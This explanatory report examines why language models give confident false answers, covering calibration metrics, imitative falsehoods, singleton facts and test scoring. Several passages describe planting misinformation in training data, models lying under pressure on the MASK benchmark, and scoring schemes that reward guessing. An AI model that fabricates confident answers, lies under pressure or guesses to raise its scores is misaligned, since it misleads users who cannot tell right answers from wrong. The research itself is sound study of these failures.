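# Why language models give confident false answers: training text, attention, instruction tuning and human feedback

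## What a confident false answer is, and how a chatbot is trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models, and they answer many questions correctly. They also make false statements in the same even tone as true ones, so readers can't tell them apart by the wording. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations, but they disagree about which errors the word should cover and, more seriously, about what causes them.

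Two ordinary questions show how different such errors can be. The first is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Studies comparing habitual knuckle-crackers with other people suggest that it probably doesn't, according to Harvard Health Publishing's *Does cracking knuckles cause arthritis?*, though many people believe it does. Arthritis UK's *Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?* (2025) describes Donald Unger, a California doctor who cracked only the knuckles of his left hand, at least twice a day, for more than six decades. X-rays then showed no arthritis in that hand. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) put a version of the question to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *TruthfulQA*, it answered, "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis." They call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely because people often write it in the model's training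 text.

The other question asks for the birthday of a little-known person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave a different date each time (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). All three were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn, and none came from a popular myth.

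### Four meanings of confidence

"Confidence" can mean at least four things in this research, and an answer can score high on one and low on another.

The most direct measure comes from the model's own arithmetic. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then either takes the likeliest token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, average the probabilities over an answer of T tokens with a geometric mean:

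$$\bar p = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T\right)^{1/T}$$

Here p_1 is the probability the model gives to the first token of the answer after reading the prompt, p_2 is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the last. Three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 average 0.957. Huang and colleagues count a wrong answer as a high-confidence error when this average reaches 0.95. Averaging keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it is long, but it can also hide a token with a low probability. In a ten-token sentence, nine tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.65, which may be the date, still average 0.964.

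Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers that five chat models had given to four sets of questions and measured the probabilities of those same answers after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. A figure for a model's confidence therefore means little unless the prompt is also known.

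A second kind of confidence is agreement. Ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers match. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and compute the entropy over the groups:

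$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of samples with meaning c. If all the samples agree in meaning, the entropy is zero. DeepSeek's three birthdays form three groups of one and give ln 3, about 1.10, the maximum for three samples. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method reached an AUROC of 0.790 at picking out wrong answers, against 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. (AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one; random guessing gives 0.5.) But the method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned the knuckle myth may repeat it in every sample, and the score will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for arbitrary errors and treat consistent misconceptions as a separate problem.

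Agreement between samples and token probability often go together, but not always. Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each high-confidence error their chat models made, and 68.4% of the errors produced the same invented answer again. Answers for the rest varied more, even though the original answer had a high average probability.

A model can also state its confidence in words, with a number such as "90%", a hedge such as "I think", or an emphatic "definitely". This stated confidence often has little relation to whether the answer is right. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, twelve models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, stated an average confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. For the six weakest models, the averages were 79.6% and 79.5%. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small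 chat models answered only 16 to 29% of ten-option exam questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their own token probabilities on the same questions.

Token probabilities may be a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence, but that ranking is less certain than any single study suggests. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that they matched accuracy better than stated confidence for every model it tested on US medical exam questions. But when Kim and Kang read the token probabilities after a different prompt, the measure that performed better changed in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set.

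Finally, a reader's confidence in an answer can differ from the model's. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an answer that the model gives a 0.46 probability of being right and the reader gives 0.95. In the paper's experiments, people saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60), while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

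Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people rely even more on answers with no expression of certainty or doubt than on emphatic ones. Emphasis is also a poor guarantee of accuracy. When they had GPT-4o add expressions of certainty or doubt to its answers in five languages, 15.22% of the strongly worded answers were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study, the figure was 49.04%.

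The birthday case is a small example of this split. Each reply was a bare date with no expression of doubt, so a person who asked once would have had no reason to hesitate, although asking three times would have shown that the model had no basis for its answers. This report uses "confident false answer" to mean a false statement that either has high probability under the model or is worded without doubt, and the difference between the two often matters.

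### Lies and hedged mistakes

A confident false answer is not necessarily a lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true. As a working definition of a model's belief, they use the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to say something else, provided that the answer stays consistent across related questions.

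By that definition, a model that always blames arthritis on knuckle-cracking is inaccurate but honest. DeepSeek's three birthday answers don't count as a belief, because they disagree. A model would be lying if it answered the knuckle question correctly when asked neutrally, then asserted the myth in a leaflet for a company that sells finger splints. Ren and colleagues had reason to separate inaccuracy from dishonesty. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). The researchers' definition doesn't settle the harder case of a model that gives the same false answer every time although its internal activity carries signs of the truth.

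A hedged mistake is still false, but it warns the reader. Unlike a plain "15 June", the answer "Possibly 15 June, but I'm not sure" prompts the reader to check. Software that reads token probabilities can likewise withhold a low-probability answer or pass it to a person, but it misses errors whose probability is above its threshold. This is why Huang and colleagues object to scoring all wrong answers alike, as most tests do.

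A model can also abstain, or decline to answer. Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. By this standard, a model that says "No comment" to everything is perfectly truthful, so they also score whether answers are informative. Telling a hedge from an assertion takes some judgement, as their knuckle example shows. GPT-3 wrote that you "may" develop arthritis from cracking your knuckles. The "may" expresses doubt about whether one person will develop it, but the sentence still asserts, without any doubt, that cracking raises the risk, and Lin and colleagues marked it false.

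### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its record. Of all the answers to which it gives 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

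where B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with confidence 0.95, and 60 are right. They all fall into one bin, and the error is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. Now add 100 answers with confidence 0.55, of which 55 are right. The ECE drops to 0.175, although the answers at 0.95 are exactly as overconfident as before.

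So a single ECE figure can mask poor calibration at high confidence, where confident false answers occur. It also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, since both increase it. Even a low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. A model that gave every answer a score of 0.6 and got 60% right would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore report AUROC as well. Kim and Kang also caution that ECE treats a score as the probability of being right, which the average probability of some tokens isn't necessarily.

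Even a perfectly calibrated model gives some confident false answers, since it is wrong on one in twenty of the answers to which it assigns a 95% probability of being correct. The problem to explain is why some models are wrong far more often at that level of confidence.

### From raw text to chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and much of the argument about confident errors concerns which stage does the damage.

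Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. It then receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. After a vast number of repetitions, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document. It isn't yet an assistant, because it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. To get answers from a base model, researchers usually put a few solved examples before the question.

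How often a fact is repeated matters a great deal at this stage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast country capitals, which appear often in training text, with birthdays, which may appear once or never. They also point out that minimising this penalty pushes a model towards calibration. For a birthday that wasn't in its training text, a well-calibrated base model would spread its probability over the whole calendar, with less than 0.3% on each date. But people write birthdays as plain facts, without "I think", so when the model picks one of those dates, the output is also worded as a fact and gives no sign of the low probability behind it.

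Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the base model to answer requests. Developers collect example requests with good replies, written by people or by another model, and continue training on them. The training uses the same next-token penalty as before, now applied to the replies. The model learns the format of an assistant's answer, which addresses the question, keeps to the point and then stops. It may also pick up other habits from the examples, including how often to admit ignorance.

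Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original chatbot. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Both methods rely on people's judgements of answers, and those people may not know whether an answer is true.

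Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that judge with a program that checks whether the result of a calculation matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests. The model receives a reward if the check succeeds. This suits mathematics and programming, but it is harder to apply to questions that have no reliable answer key.

Researchers often call all the stages after pretraining "post-training". Developers mix, repeat and reorder the stages, but some publish the model as it stood after each one. Huang and colleagues follow one such series, built on Llama 3.1 8B, from base model to SFT to DPO to RLVR. These series are valuable because researchers can ask a model the same question before and after a given stage.

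### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network made of a stack of similar layers. Mistral-7B, a small model that appears in many of the experiments, has 32 layers. The network turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to the numbers in each list.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. In "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it can bring information about the name forward to the word "on", where the model has to produce a date. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, and the feed-forward parts of all the layers together store much of what the model has learned about the world. This division between moving information and supplying stored knowledge is only approximate.

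After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This makes a modest difference in score into a large difference in probability. If two tokens hold nearly all the probability and one scores 3 points higher, its probability is about 0.95. The probabilities always add up to 1, even when the model hasn't stored the relevant fact. Because there is no separate output for missing knowledge, a model can express ignorance only by giving high probability to words such as "I don't know", and it has to learn when to do so.

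### Five explanations and where they part

Researchers have blamed every part of this process for confident false answers. Some hold that models repeat false beliefs from their training text, as with the knuckles. Others argue that next-word prediction makes models guess at facts they have rarely or never seen, and that models keep guessing because tests give no credit for "I don't know". A third group blames attention, which retrieves whatever fits the context and has no step for checking whether it is true. A fourth blames instruction tuning, because developers train models to answer questions whose answers the models never learned. A fifth blames human preferences, because people reward answers that sound sure or agree with them. These views can all be partly right, but they differ on four questions: which stage of training makes wrong answers confident, whether the model in some sense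 knows that its answer is wrong, whether training for approval makes models more convincing than correct, and whether the causes compound one another.

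## The view that models repeat false beliefs from their training text

The first explanation is that models learn false answers from their training text. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and people write some falsehoods far more often than the truths that contradict them.

Take the knuckle question, with invented figures. Suppose the question appears 1,000 times in the training text. In 700 cases the reply blames knuckle-cracking for arthritis, and in 300 it says that nothing much happens. If we treat each reply as a single unit, the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match these shares:

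$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.95 and the myth 0.05 would have an average penalty of about 2.11, more than three times that of a model that matched the proportions in the text, so training would move its probabilities back towards the myth. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so a myth that makes up 70% of the text would appear in every answer.

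The model in this example is perfectly calibrated about what people write, but it is wrong about knuckles because most of the writers are wrong. More text of the same kind or a larger model wouldn't help, since either would only bring the estimate closer to 0.7. If 96% of the text repeated a myth, the model's error would pass the 0.95 threshold for high confidence.

### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 to look for errors of this kind. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't test in advance. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Because more than half of the questions were kept for giving GPT-3 trouble, a TruthfulQA score is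 not an error rate for ordinary questions.

With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 was truthful on 20% of the questions. A prompt that told it to be truthful raised this to 58%, the best result of any model in the original study. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250 questions.

More surprisingly, larger models did worse. GPT-3's truthfulness fell from 37% at 350 million parameters to 20% at 175 billion. A second family of models, GPT-Neo/J, showed a similar decline, although Lin and colleagues hadn't selected any questions based on its answers. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered, "You smash a mirror," and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

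As in the mirror example, many of the small models' truthful answers were useless, which weakens the finding. When only answers that were both true and informative counted, GPT-3's score rose slightly with size, from 14% to 18%. But useless answers can't fully explain the finding, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities of fixed true and false answers.

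Low scores alone don't prove that models imitate falsehoods, since the questions might have been too hard or oddly worded. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in a question so that it no longer touched on a popular falsehood. The largest GPT-3 model wrongly said that fortune cookies came from China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States. On these control questions, larger models were more truthful in every model family. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The models could evidently handle questions of this form, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every weakness in how the models handle meaning.

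Lin and colleagues later added results in which the decline with size reversed for the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind (Gopher) and OpenAI (InstructGPT). The best of the new models, a GPT-3 model with a web browser, still scored far below humans. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for honest and helpful answers, and without that training, larger versions again did worse. DeepMind had filtered Gopher's pretraining text more heavily in favour of scientific sources.

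TruthfulQA scores for newer models are harder to interpret because the questions have been public for five years. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists common ways that test questions get into training text, such as copies of the test files, blog posts that discuss the answers, and instruction-tuning sets that contain similar questions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) flagged Google's Gemma 7B as contaminated on TruthfulQA. Such leaks can raise scores greatly. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites a 13-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-4 on leaked benchmarks, and paraphrasing had hidden the leak from standard checks. A high TruthfulQA score may mean only that a model has learned the answers to well-known test questions.

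### Counting and tracing the false claims

A more direct approach is to count the false claims in the text. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched three public collections of training text for documents that mention both halves of each of 12 disputed medical claims, such as "vaccines" and "autism". They used GPT-4o to classify whether a sample of the documents supported or rejected the claim. In one collection, Dolma, they estimated that 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, but these were only 31% of the documents that either supported or rejected the link. Just 330 documents supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but these were 66% of the documents that supported or rejected it.

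Jia and colleagues also tested three models trained on these collections on the claims. None denied that magnet therapy works for arthritis or that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer, the two claims with the highest shares of support. False answers tracked the share of documents supporting a claim more closely than the number of such documents, as the knuckle calculation suggests. But this is a correlation across twelve claims and three small models, and the claims also differ in other ways.

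In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed most of those differences by training small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched the text would give each version half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When all the errors of a type followed one false rule, the figure was 49%, and it stayed near 50% in later models of up to 3 billion parameters. When 80% of the text followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 90% of comparisons.

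A popular myth resembles the single false rule more than the random errors, because people who are wrong about knuckle cracking all make the same mistake. That may be why models can stay accurate despite many careless errors in their training text but still repeat myths. However, the models tested here are tiny by commercial standards, and they did show some preference for the truth over one false rule, which changed only the first step of a calculation.

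Neither study identifies the source of a particular answer. OLMoTrace, a tool developed at the Allen Institute for AI (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output word for word, so it fails when the text has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code and found that it often lost the true source of longer passages once the variables had been renamed. It would presumably also miss a myth retold in different words. Even an exact match shows only that the sentence was in the training text, not that it caused the answer.

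Influence functions are meant to identify which training documents caused a model's output. They estimate how the output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training, without retraining the model. Jia and colleagues suggest using them to find the documents that led to medical answers, but the estimates are approximate and require a lot of computation for large models.

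### Planting falsehoods

The strongest evidence that false training text causes false answers comes from experiments that add false statements to the text. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, but police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from such posts, which made up less than 2% of the tokens. They trained other copies of the model with corrected posts or neutral text in place of those passages.

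They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 for those trained on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson. The effect varied across three repeat runs (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), but neither comparison group produced more than one such answer in any run. The wording of the posts also had its own effect. Models still asserted arrests when the training posts gave the correct figure of 24 but referred to arson arrests.

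Tian and Rizoiu also trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 false statements for each country. On direct prompts, the models scored the false capital above the true one at least 95.8% of the time on average. In a separate game, the models were asked whether the capital was among four listed cities, and a fixed rule used their replies to pick one city out of eight. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3% of games. Repetition had changed the direct answer far more than other answers that depend on the same fact, which complicates the idea that a model acquires a false belief.

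### Kinds of writers

How often a false belief appears in the training text as a whole can't fully explain whether a model repeats it. The same GPT-3 model that was truthful on 58% of TruthfulQA with the helpful prompt was truthful on only 12.5% after a prompt with sample answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for such shifts. Health agencies and conspiracy sites disagree about vaccines, but they also differ in style and in what else they claim. A model that has learned which styles and claims go together can infer from a prompt which kind of writer it is continuing, and answer as that writer would. A myth's frequency would then matter mostly within the kind of text that the prompt resembles.

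Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. They used a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a question would be truthful, based on the model's internal activity after it had processed the question but before it had written anything. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, reached about 65%, above chance but far from reliable.

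Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, and its truthfulness on the remaining questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%, and training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions did not improve it. A model can't learn about the climate from being told that blood type doesn't affect personality, so they conclude that the training had shifted Alpaca towards imitating a truthful kind of writer.

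On 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, however, the rise was only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain may come from quirks of TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer there. A fifth of the questions was enough to produce the full gain, so even a partial leak of TruthfulQA can raise a model's score on the rest.

A toy experiment with made-up arithmetic gave the researchers full control over the writers. Each equation carried a label for its writer, and each symbol had a true meaning and a false one. When some writers used the true meaning of nearly every symbol and others of almost none, a small transformer applied the true meaning to a symbol it had never seen a truthful writer use. It did not do this when each writer was right about a different set of symbols.

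The account would also explain another finding of Jia and colleagues. When asked directly whether there was evidence for a disputed medical claim, four general-purpose models denied the claim in 85% of answers and supported it in 10%. When the question took the claim for granted, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%. A question like that is more likely to appear on a site selling the treatment than in a medical journal, and commercial sites and personal blogs were among the main sources of supporting documents. But the results would be the same if the models simply tended to accept whatever a question assumes.

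### Corrections, and claims too new for the training text

A difficulty for this view is that the training text also contains corrections, especially of famous myths, and today's assistants often repeat those corrections. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

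A defender can answer that the argument was always about the share of documents that support a claim. Only 4% of the Dolma documents that took a side supported the idea that vaccines contain microchips, so models should deny it, and all four general models did when asked directly. This reply is fair, but it narrows the view, because imitation should then cause false answers mainly where a falsehood is common and few people have corrected it.

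Corrections in the text may also be less effective than one would hope. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The models still moved towards the false claims, and the notices weakened this effect only for the most outlandish claims. Yet the same models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. By contrast, few false claims remained after training on Tian and Rizoiu's corrected posts, which gave the accurate account. The two experiments are too different for a firm comparison, but a model may well learn some of a myth from a debunking article that retells it at length before rejecting it.

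Chatbots still give wrong answers about some current false claims. In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the results of a trial with several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Its reporters asked the models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their fact check of it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, mostly about pictures and video. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one of the Gemini models accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Google objected that the trial had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. OpenAI also said that the trial hadn't tested the ordinary ChatGPT experience. The error count also doesn't show how often the chatbots were right.

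A more basic problem with using the trial as evidence about training text is that it doesn't separate the effects of training text from those of web search. Many of the claims were too new to have been in the training text. Soon after Full Fact published its article, some chatbots switched to correct answers that cited it, so they were evidently drawing on the web. The original errors could also have come from the web, or from misreading an image. The same problem applies to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). It reports that chatbots' rate of repeating false claims in NewsGuard's tests had doubled in a year, but over that year developers had given them web access and made them decline fewer questions.

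Imitation also can't explain details that nobody wrote, such as the three dates DeepSeek gave for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would lead a base model to make errors even if its training text contained none.

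## The view that next-word prediction and test scoring make models guess

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang set out this view in a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that pretraining makes a model guess at facts it has no way of knowing, and that developers then have a reason to leave the guesses in, because guessing raises scores on the tests they compete on. Vempala is at Georgia Tech, and the other three have worked at OpenAI, which publishes scores on many of the tests they criticise.

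Kalai and colleagues hardly changed the theorems between the preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, but they changed the emphasis. They added an experiment on four commercial models to support the argument about tests. The preprint stressed that the result doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time, since any program fitted to the overall distribution of human text would make the same errors. The *Nature* version keeps the proof but presents it as a result about next-word prediction, which is how developers pretrain today's models.

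### Judging statements and writing them

The proof starts with a task that looks easier than writing, which is to label a statement such as "Adam Kalai's birthday is 15 June" as valid or as an error. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are a random sample of plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be used for this task by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods.

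Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's errors as a judge set a minimum for its errors as a writer:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_judge is the share of statements the model mislabels, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between two shares for the statements that the model puts above the threshold: their share of the model's output and their share of real text.

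The judge can err by accepting a falsehood or by rejecting a true statement. It accepts a falsehood when the model gave that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so an accepted falsehood adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. The judge rejects a true statement when the model gave it too little probability. If δ is zero, statements below the threshold make up the same share of the model's output as of real text, where they are all true. True statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so falsehoods must make up the rest of that share.

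The bound is tightest for a birthday that the model never read. There is one true date and 364 false ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so as a judge it rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the test. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or about 0.997. The model's real error rate when it writes a date is 364/365, also about 0.997. If the model had learned the birthday and put nearly all its probability on the right date, it would judge every statement correctly, and the bound would fall below zero and no longer limit the error rate.

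The argument requires δ to be small, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this after pretraining. Suppose the model gives too much total probability to the statements above the threshold. Scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would then reduce the training penalty. An algorithm that adjusts billions of parameters to reduce the penalty should find such an easy improvement, and δ measures how much of that improvement remains. A small δ is a weaker condition than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold.

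The same inequality applies to errors that don't come from missing facts. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. Here the model is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones because of how it represents the problem, and more text of the same kind might not help.

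### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once. They call these questions singletons. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population one hasn't yet seen. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 birthday statements each contain the only mention of a person. Turing's method estimates that the next statement has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. The 200 statements are used only to make this estimate. A model may remember all 200 of those birthdays and make its errors on people it never read about.

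With N training examples, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. If 20% of the training examples are singletons, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, the model is calibrated and N is 100 million, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With only 10,000 examples the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is useless for small collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can do about this well. For the same 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%. This is the basis for their rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

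The rule assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the text mentions them, that the facts follow no pattern, and that each can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if people ask about facts in different proportions or if a fact can be written in several ways, but fewer where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Country capitals, which the text repeats, have a singleton rate of zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns (2026) as largely confirming the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

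The theory explains invented references less well. Academics mention their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should be singletons (facts that appear only once in the training text), yet made-up citations are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They may well be right, but then a low singleton rate doesn't predict a low error rate, and defenders of the theory can turn to a second cause whenever the first one fails.

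### Models that can say "I don't know"

The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid output and allows any number of such replies in the training text. The problem remains because a calibrated model would abstain about as often as the people who wrote the text and guess the rest of the time.

The bound doesn't force a chatbot to make errors, however. A model could avoid them all by answering correctly for everyone it has read about and saying "I don't know" for the remaining 20%. But real text, which the model was trained to imitate, gives those people's birthdays, so the model's output differs from it on a fifth of the questions. δ is therefore 0.2, and the bound drops to about zero. Avoiding the errors means giving up calibration in this sense, which a later stage of training can do. Kalai and colleagues state in a heading of the preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base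 models. Their example of a system that avoids them combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and declines to answer anything else.

Other theorists are less optimistic, and the preprint cites several who hold that hallucination is inevitable. It also cites work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on a trade-off between validity and breadth. They prove that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The preprint's result is compatible with this one, since the database with a calculator avoids errors by answering almost nothing. The disagreement is over how much usefulness a model has to give up to stop guessing.

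A more serious limit is that the pretraining half of the argument explains falsehoods worded without doubt but not high-confidence errors, which need some further cause. A calibrated base model states its guess at an unknown birthday as a fact but gives the date a very low probability. A model that gave one wrong date a probability of 0.95 would be badly calibrated, so δ would be large and the theorem would not account for the error.

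### Why a guess scores better

Chatbots still guess after extensive training beyond pretraining, much of it meant to reduce hallucination. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None said it didn't know or asked for context.

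Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance is better than abstaining. They looked at ten influential tests, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

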